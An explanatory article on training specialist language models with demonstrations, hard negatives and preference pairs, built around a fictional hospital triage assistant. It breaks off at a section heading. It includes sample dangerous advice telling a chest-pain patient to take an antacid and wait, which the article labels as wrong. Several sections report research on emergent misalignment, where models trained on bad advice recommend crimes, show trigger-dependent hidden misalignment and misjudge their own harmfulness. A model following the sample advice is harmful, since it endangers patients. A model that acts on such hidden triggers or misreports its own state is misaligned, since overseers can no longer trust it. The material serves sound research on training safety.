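# Hard negatives, demonstrations and preference data for specialist language models

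## What examples train a specialist model, and how does it learn from them?

A specialist language model is a general language model that a developer has trained further for one task or professional field, such as medical triage, code completion or content moderation. The general model has already learned grammar, facts and much professional vocabulary from a very large body of text. The further training uses far fewer examples, so their content matters a great deal. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for methods that learn from preferences, the choice of algorithm is "far less important than the initial model and the ...".

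Some training examples show the model a good answer to imitate, and others pair a good answer with a bad one. Most of the difficulty comes from the bad answers, because wrong answers that closely resemble the right one have improved models in some experiments and made them worse in others.

### A triage assistant and its examples

In this fictional example, a hospital is building a triage assistant, a model that reads a patient's message and advises how urgently to seek care. A patient writes: "I'm 58 and have diabetes. For an hour I've had a tight feeling across my chest and an ache in my jaw. It eased when I sat down. Can I wait and see my doctor tomorrow?"

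| Kind of example | Its content for this message |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Call emergency services now. Chest tightness with an ache in the jaw can be a heart attack, even if it eases. Do not drive yourself." |
| Expert reasoning example | "Age and diabetes both raise the risk of heart disease. Tightness with jaw pain fits a cardiac cause. Relief on sitting down does not rule one out, since pain from narrowed heart arteries often eases with rest. Nobody can exclude a heart attack by message. Call emergency services now." |
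| Easy wrong answer | "Put an ice pack on your ankle and keep it raised." |
| Hard negative | "Pain that eases with rest usually comes from a muscle or from acid reflux. Take an antacid, eat lightly tonight and see your doctor tomorrow. Call emergency services if the pain returns." |
| Preference pair | The patient's message with two answers: the demonstration's answer, labelled "chosen", and the hard negative, labelled "rejected". |

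The hard negative sounds like careful advice. It gives a common explanation, a remedy and a warning about when to call for help. Its one serious fault is that it delays help, which could be fatal for this patient.

### Learning from a demonstration

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to give a supplied answer a higher probability. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small, adds up how improbable the supplied answer is:

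$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the patient's message. The supplied answer *y* has *T* tokens; *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *y<sub><t</sub>* stands for all the answer's tokens before it. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model assigns to the token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The logarithm is natural. If "emergency" has a probability of 0.25 at its place in the answer, it adds 1.39 to the loss, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training changes θ in small steps that reduce the loss.

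The same formula applies to the expert reasoning example. Its answer is longer, so most of the loss comes from the reasoning and little from the final instruction.

The formula does not include the hard negative. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising the probability of the demonstration's answer lowers the combined probability of the others. The formula does not determine how that loss is divided, and the advice to take an antacid may lose hardly any probability.

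### Learning from a preference pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) includes the rejected answer in the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.

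The shortcut rests on two pieces of mathematics. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r* is an answer's reward and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other piece is a known solution to the second stage of the older procedure: the ideal model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), divided by a constant *Z*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt. Solving that for the reward gives

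$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\ell(x,y) + \log Z(x)\bigr], \qquad \ell(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the ideal model, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and ℓ is the answer's log-ratio.

*Z*(*x*) is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The separate reward model drops out, and the loss needs only probabilities from the two language models:

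$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

*D* is the collection of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. Each pair consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>*. ℓ<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*) is an answer's log-ratio, computed with the model in training instead of the ideal one. It is the logarithm of the ratio π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*). π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole answer under the model in training, which is the product of its token probabilities, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same quantity under the reference model. The log-ratio is positive when training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when less probable.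 The positive number β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. According to OpenAI's developer guide, β can be set from 0 to 2, and higher values are more conservative.

In the chest-pain example, partway through training with β at 0.1, the chosen answer of the pair has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as in the reference model. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 37% as probable as in the reference model.

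- Margin: 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3
- Loss: −log σ(0.3) = −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554
- Gradient weight: σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.426

The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to the gradient weight of 0.426 times β, or about 0.043. At the start of preference training the two models are identical, so the margin is zero, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. If the assistant had instead come to favour the antacid advice by the same margin of 0.3, the loss would be 0.854 and the weight 0.574. Pairs in the wrong order therefore get more weight than pairs in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

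The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 therefore give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.554, even though the right advice has become less probable. Researchers call this drop in probability likelihood displacement.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that requires a way to score answers rather than a set of written answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores each. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model changes. Suppose the triage assistant writes four answers and only one correctly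 sends the patient to emergency care. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give that answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt about which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers therefore often generate many more answers per prompt than in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

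### Where the hard negative comes from

The idea that a close wrong example can teach something a remote one cannot goes back to Winston's *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), an MIT doctoral thesis about a program that learned to recognise structures of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, recount how the program learned what an arch is. The teacher showed it two upright blocks with a third on top, and the program stored a description of the blocks and the relations between them. The teacher then showed it the same blocks with the uprights touching and said that this was not an arch. The two descriptions differed mainly in the contact between the uprights, so the program added a rule against contact. It learned that support was essential from another non-arch, in which the top block had no support. Finally, the teacher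 showed it a true arch with a wedge on top, and the program widened its description of the top block from a brick to any prism.

Winston called such non-examples near misses. In *Learning*, a 2010 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, he said of the arch example that one near miss had taught "something definite from a single example". But the method was fragile, and Minsky and Papert warned that examples in the wrong order could send the program "irreparably off the track".

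Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, connect Winston's near misses with hard negative mining in computer vision, citing Felzenszwalb and colleagues (2008). A program that detects people in photographs has to reject a huge number of background patches, nearly all of them obvious. Developers run a half-trained detector over pictures without people, collect the patches it mistakes for people, such as a coat on a hook, and train it again on those. Text retrieval adopted the same method. A search model learns from a question, a passage that answers it, and a passage that shares many of the question's words without answering it.

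Winston's program compared two explicit descriptions and could isolate the relation that made the difference. In DPO training, a language model receives two whole answers and a label showing which is preferred. The update acts on the tokens of both answers, including any that were good, without first isolating what made one answer better.

### Four meanings of "hard"

Researchers now use "hard" for at least four different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

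The most important kind of hard negative for language models is a wrong answer that looks right. Hamdan and Yuret take an example from a school science test that asks which substance is a compound. The correct answer is table salt. "Salt water" is a hard negative because it is wrong but plausible, while "reduce the energy requirements" is irrelevant because it answers some other question.

For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, a hard negative is a difficult input rather than a wrong answer. If the hospital also wants to flag messages from people in immediate danger, a hard negative might be: "My father died of a heart attack last year. He had pain in his chest and jaw. Which warning signs should I learn?" The message contains several of the alarming words, but its sender is well.

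A difficult pair is a preference pair whose two answers are hard to rank. For example, both might tell the patient to call an ambulance, one more warmly and the other more briefly. If both are acceptable, the label "rejected" produces a mislabelled negative, and training lowers the probability of good advice. Developers often discard such pairs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a language model to judge the pairs for one of their reward models. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. A filter like this would keep the chest-pain pair if the judging model scored the call to emergency services more than a point above the antacid advice. If the scores were closer, the filter would discard the pair,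 even though it is the one the hospital most needs.

Hard negatives are different from cases that are hard for people. A woman of 72 who reports nausea and unusual tiredness, with no chest pain, may be having a heart attack, and an experienced nurse can miss it. Any triage nurse should get the message from the 58-year-old right, but a language model could easily produce a wrong answer to it. Hard negatives may therefore be common in a dataset of routine cases and rare in a dataset of cases that clinicians find difficult.

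### The usual order of training

Developers normally train a model on demonstrations first, then on preference pairs. DPO changes the probabilities of answers relative to a reference model, so the reference should already be able to produce sensible answers in the field. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when they have one. Otherwise, they first train a model on the chosen answers alone. OpenAI similarly advises running SFT on some or all of the chosen answers, then applying DPO to the result.

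DiagnosticSLM, a model for diagnosing car faults, was trained in this order, with one stage added at the start. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, on 206 million tokens of automotive text. For SFT, they combined about 20,000 automotive demonstrations written by GPT-4o with 52,000 general ones. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. Their main test had 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for mechanics' certification exams.

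| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction-trained version | 36.5% |
| After automotive text only | 23.5% |
| After automotive demonstrations only | 38.2% |
| After automotive text, then automotive demonstrations | 44.4% |
| After automotive text, demonstrations and DPO | 45.3% |

After training on automotive text alone, the model scored low because it picked option C for 868 of the 876 questions. Training on demonstrations largely corrected this, and the two stages together did clearly better than either alone. The DPO stage added only about eight correct answers, which could well be chance, and its preference pairs were not specific to cars. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat it with automotive pairs. DiagnosticSLM is therefore decent evidence for specialist demonstrations, but almost none for specialist preference data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,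 a general model with eight billion parameters, scored 46.9% on the same test without any of this training.

The order has exceptions. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by GRPO alone, without SFT, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers began training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with several thousand demonstrations. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, since a simple rule can check the final number. A hospital could similarly check an assistant's urgency level against a clinician's label, but it has no such rule for checking whether the explanation was sound or whether the patient would have understood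 it.

### Who can do this now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which lets developers upload a file of examples and receive a specialist version of one of its models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Microsoft still offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but only to customers who had signed up by 31 March 2026, and it guaranteed training only until the end of September.

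A hospital that starts today can use neither service. The most dependable option is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and train on their own machines, so patients' messages stay within the hospital. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, a type sold for gaming computers. The three training stages took 309 GPU-hours in all, or about six and a half days with both cards running. For the DPO stage, they saved memory by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Lambert notes that a developer can also save memory by computing the reference model's probabilities once, in advance, instead of keeping a second model loaded during training.

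Kumar and colleagues used about 5,400 GPU-hours to expand and clean the automotive text with a larger model, more than seventeen times the GPU-hours used for all the training that followed. That figure excludes the work of the specialists who checked the material. It also doesn't cover automotive preference pairs, because the team had not yet made any.

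## What does a model learn from wrong answers?

DPO always trains on a wrong answer together with a better one, so it is hard to tell how much the wrong answer contributed. Hamdan and Yuret separated the two by training one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones. In their tests, the copy trained on wrong answers learned far more per example. Other researchers have trained models to imitate wrong answers. Some of those models did better on exams, but others gave harmful advice, such as recommending a bank robbery.

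### One copy for right answers, another for wrong ones

Hamdan and Yuret call their method Likra, short for likelihood ratio. They started from Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained one copy by SFT on up to 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. The other copy got the same questions, each with a wrong option picked at random from the multiple-choice list. Both copies had the same training loss, so the second learned to give wrong answers a high probability. Likra then scores each option *a* for a new question *q* by

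$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{+}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{-}(a \mid q)$$

where π<sub>+</sub> is the copy trained on right answers and π<sub>−</sub> the copy trained on wrong ones. The option with the highest score wins.

Invented figures for the question about which substance is a compound show how this works. The first copy gives "salt water" a log-probability of −3.8 and "table salt" −4.0, so on its own it would choose wrongly. The second copy gives them −3.0 and −5.0. Subtracting the second copy's figures from the first's gives scores of −0.8 for salt water and +1.0 for table salt, so Likra chooses table salt.

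Hamdan and Yuret tested three models on the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge, the science exam from which the training questions also came.

| Model | Before this training | SFT on right answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, Mistral-7B scored 84.7% after SFT and 96.3% with Likra.

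Most of the improvement on ARC came suddenly, between 64 and 256 wrong examples. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right examples added less than one point on average. The right examples were hardly needed, because the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the original Mistral-7B.

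The experiments also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. Near misses such as "salt water" worked best. Answers to other science questions and text from a different test, such as "is playing the piano", worked less well. The unrelated text still brought Likra to about 70%, which is better than SFT, so part of the gain may have little to do with learning from mistakes. Some phrases are fairly probable after almost any question, and subtracting a second log-probability discounts them. The further rise from 70% to 81% depended on the wrong answers being plausible.

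Hamdan and Yuret measured how training changed the probabilities each copy gave to different answers to the test questions. Training on right answers made right answers more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers gave plausible wrong answers a much higher probability and right answers a lower one, although it had seen no right answers in its further training. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the original model already had the knowledge, since wrong answers to a few hundred questions could not supply the facts needed for others. But people who write exams may word wrong options in habitual ways, and this copy could have learned to recognize that wording instead. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the wrong options in the test came from the same source as those in training.

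All the tests were multiple choice and in English. Likra can score supplied answers but cannot easily write its own, because it consists of two models that assign different probabilities to each next word. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using it to check answers. A hospital could use it to choose among four levels of urgency, but would need another model to write the advice to the patient.

### Imitating failed reasoning

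The second copy in Likra is an ordinary SFT model trained on wrong answers. It does no harm there because the more probability it assigns to an answer, the lower Likra scores that answer. Used alone, it would imitate mistakes, and one might expect it to do worse at everything.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found otherwise. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, write out step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Developers usually keep the solutions whose final answer matches the answer key and throw the rest away. Tian and colleagues trained some models on the matching solutions, some on the failed ones and some on both. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

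| Test | Before this training | Matching solutions | Failed solutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| MMLU (many school and professional subjects) | 55.8 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 26.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 57.3 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 |

Training on failed solutions worked as well as training on matching ones for mathematics and much better for other subjects. Across five models, its advantage on tests of general reasoning averaged 12 percentage points.

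Tian and colleagues argue that a failed solution still contains a lot of sound reasoning. In one example, a model calculating a car's average speed from a graph misreads the scale of the vertical axis and gets a distance of 320 miles instead of 160. The rest of its working is correct, including the division by five hours, but its answer is 64 miles per hour instead of 32. SFT on this solution therefore teaches mostly correct reasoning, along with one misreading. Failed solutions also vary more than successful ones, so a model cannot lower its loss by memorising a few patterns. After training on failed solutions, the models wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often and considered more possibilities before answering.

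But many of the failed solutions may have been correct. Tian and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the errors. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 failed mathematics solutions, or 71%, in a category for wrong answer keys and for correct answers that the checking program had misread. Gemini's labels could be wrong too, but if they are right, these solutions are mislabelled negatives, and training on them is training on correct solutions. The advantage of failed solutions was much smaller when Tian and colleagues trained on MMLU instead, where only 23% fell into this category and the share of real mistakes was therefore larger. Failed solutions then beat matching ones by an average of 2 points on mathematics, and all four Qwen models did worse on general reasoning, the field they had trained in.

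The table also shows that a developer need not choose. Training on both kinds gave nearly all the benefit of training on failures alone. Tian and colleagues improved on this with a method called GLOW, which gives each example a weight of

$$w = a\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(b\,\Delta)\bigr)$$

where Δ is how far the example's loss fell since the previous pass through the data, and *a* and *b* are constants. Examples that the model is slow to learn get more weight. With GLOW, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on both kinds scored 55.2% on mathematics and 74.0% on MMLU. The method does not use the labels, so a wrong answer key cannot mislead it.

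How far the benefit extends is unclear. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT on failed reasoning did not consistently improve models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Using manufactured wrong solutions as the rejected answers in DPO worked better.

### Imitating bad advice

Tian and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, but a second line of research measured whether they were harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training examples contained only code. They called it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

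*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong health answer might tell the reader never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and were harder to spot, like the antacid advice for the patient with chest pain.

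Wang and colleagues then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and gave them 44 test prompts, most of them outside the training field. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. A model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

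Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The difference may come partly from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which were scored as incoherent. But subtle errors were clearly no safer, so a hard negative that ends up among the demonstrations is at least as dangerous as a ridiculous answer.

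Wang and colleagues got a similar result without supplying any wrong answers. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. The model became misaligned in several of the fields they tried. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

How often a model gives harmful answers depends heavily on the test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice was misaligned in 26.8% of its answers to 168 prompts from outside medicine. The rate was 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured only 4.5% after bad medical advice, with a different model and eight open-ended questions. *Characterizing the Consistency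 of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 350 questions ten times each and scored only the most harmful of the ten answers. By that measure, models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave a harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions. A hospital model that serves the public will get similar questions many times, so its worst answer in ten matters as well as its average.

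Even wrong answers to trivia questions can make a model harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 800 such answers. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1 and again based on the worst of ten answers, rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The training examples closely resemble those Hamdan and Yuret used for their second copy, which also paired factual questions with short wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret had no reason to ask that copy for advice, so nobody knows whether it became harmful too.

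### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. They warn that smaller shares may also be enough, since studies of deliberately poisoned data have changed models' behaviour with much less.

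In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used bad advice alone and varied the amount. Training the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice made about 45% of its answers misaligned. A random 5% of those examples, about 295, had at least as large an effect, but a single pass through 1% did not.

Together, the two studies suggest that the good examples matter as much as the bad ones. About 300 bad answers had the full effect in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, but 300 bad answers mixed with 5,700 good ones produced no measurable misalignment in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed.

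Some bad examples also do more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it makes to the model's parameters with the change that would make harmful answers more likely. Training on one selection of 5% of the examples led to about 60% misaligned answers, while another selection of the same size led to about 20%. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate from 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A safety classifier had marked every example as unsafe and was worse at identifying the influential ones. An example's length and loss were also poor predictors of its influence. A developer therefore can't make such data safe by deleting the answers that look worst.

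### What an answer suggests about its author

Why would wrong advice about cars lead to bank robbery? One explanation, which researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model, starts from the text on which a language model first trained. Many kinds of people wrote it, and the model learned to continue text in the manner of each. Suppose its answers are a weighted mixture:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,p_k(y \mid x)$$

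Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that an author of type *k* would give answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that type. SFT can easily lower its loss by raising the weights of the author types that would write the supplied answers. Those types also behave in characteristic ways on other subjects.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a 99% weight on a sincere adviser, who gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers, and a 1% weight on a malicious adviser, who gives it in half. If the weights followed Bayes' rule, one dangerous answer would raise the malicious adviser's weight to 34%, and a second would raise it to 96%. Good answers would lower it again, with about six needed to cancel one dangerous answer. The figures are invented, and SFT does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation is consistent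 with two of the findings above, that a small number of bad answers can be enough and that their share of the data matters.

It also suggests why failed reasoning might be harmless. A sincere student makes mistakes in mathematics about as readily as anyone else, so a failed solution is little evidence of whether its author means well. Wang and colleagues' wrong answers in mathematics and science also caused misalignment, so the subject doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o had written those answers to be wrong, as requested, whereas Qwen3-8B's failed solutions were attempts at correct ones. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no study here has compared honest and deliberate errors on the same questions while measuring both exam scores and harmful answers.

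Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence that a feature inside GPT-4o contributes to the misalignment caused by training on bad data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature they identified was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o led the model to give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the models trained on bad data reduced misalignment. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which tests had not yet shown any harmful answers.

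Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers were neither harmful nor false, so the result is hard to explain with any account that relies on harm in the examples. It fits the author account only if people who express such tastes in ordinary text are also more often hostile or ironic, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

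Li and colleagues think the idea that training gives a model an evil character explains too little, because a model that had simply swapped characters should give harmful answers in every subject. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representation before the training. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Untrained models that were told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. Changing the form of the data, by rewriting advice as computer code or code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same.

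Weckauff and colleagues found another inconsistency when they showed their models descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one, and asked each model which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the harmful one at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the well-behaved one every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. So a developer cannot rely on asking a model whether it has become harmful.

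These results count against the idea that a single evil character takes over on every prompt. They fit the mixture better if its weights depend on the prompt, as the *x* in *w<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) allows. Training on bad medical advice would then do the most damage on questions that resemble a patient's, which a triage assistant routinely receives.

### Saying that the answer is wrong

Likra marks wrong answers by subtracting their probability, and DPO by placing them on the rejected side of a pair. SFT can mark them only in the text itself. Betley and colleagues did this by keeping their insecure code unchanged but having the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not show misalignment on the study's standard questions. A sincere teacher would also write faulty code if asked to, so the example no longer points to a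 malicious author.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method, inoculation prompting. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it when the model was in use. Misalignment fell sharply in all three of their settings, including the one with odd tastes. For insecure code, they also tried an instruction of similar length and wording that did not mention any fault, but it did not help. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

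The method has a serious drawback for a hospital, because the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. An inoculated triage assistant could still tell patients with chest pain to take an antacid, even if it no longer recommended crime.

The instruction also has to elicit the bad behavior from the model before training. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), such instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Earlier work had linked stronger instructions of this kind with better protection.

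In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that marking can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching and, as before, it was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions. But when they worded the same questions like classroom requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction also gave harmful answers under harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI."

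The source of the wrong answers made a difference here too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When they tested the model with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. GPT-4.1 would have assigned a higher probability to its own false answers, which is consistent with Tan and colleagues' explanation.

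### Reversing the effect

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse, at least on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to correct the broader misalignment without fully correcting the original fault, so a hospital would need correct medical examples to fully correct a model trained on bad ones.

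Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their trivia models on the correct answers to the same 800 questions, and the smaller models recovered less than the largest. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the average for all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The difference matters for hospitals that train small open models on their own machines.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a small amount of misalignment remained after much longer corrective training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.41% when the model was told to format its answer as code, as in the original training.

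Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. Adding the code-formatting instruction raised the rate to 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the complaint was about a fishing trip.

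A hospital that tests its assistant only on general safety questions could therefore miss the damage. If the hospital finds wrong advice about chest pain among its demonstrations, it should test the retrained model on messages about chest pain, written in patients' own words and in the format the assistant will use.

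## How are hard negatives made?

Developers make hard negatives in five main ways. They collect a model's own errors, retrieve cases similar to those errors, change one critical fact, filter a large pool of answers with a checking program, or train a second model to write convincing errors. With any method, they also have to confirm that the rejected answer is wrong.

### Collecting the model's own errors

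The simplest source of wrong answers is the model itself. *APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this source to improve specialist models for mathematics, coding and instruction following. It first trained two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on a mixture of general and specialist demonstrations. Each model then answered the questions in its own training data, and a second model, Prometheus 2, scored each answer against the reference answer. Each low-scoring answer became the rejected half of a preference pair, with the reference answer as the chosen half.

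A hospital could give the message about chest pain to its half-trained triage assistant and get this:

> "Chest tightness that goes away when you sit down often comes from a strained muscle. Rest today, and book an appointment with your doctor if it happens again."

Such an answer has the advantage of showing a mistake the assistant actually makes. But a model's own errors are not necessarily subtle, and Rao and colleagues got better results using only the low-scoring answers than using all of them.

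The scoring needs a separate model. When Llama-2-7B scored its own answers, it finally reached 34.8% in mathematics, compared with 39.2% when Prometheus 2 did the scoring. With self-scoring, its result for instruction following was 18.7%, slightly lower than before the preference training.

### Retrieving similar cases

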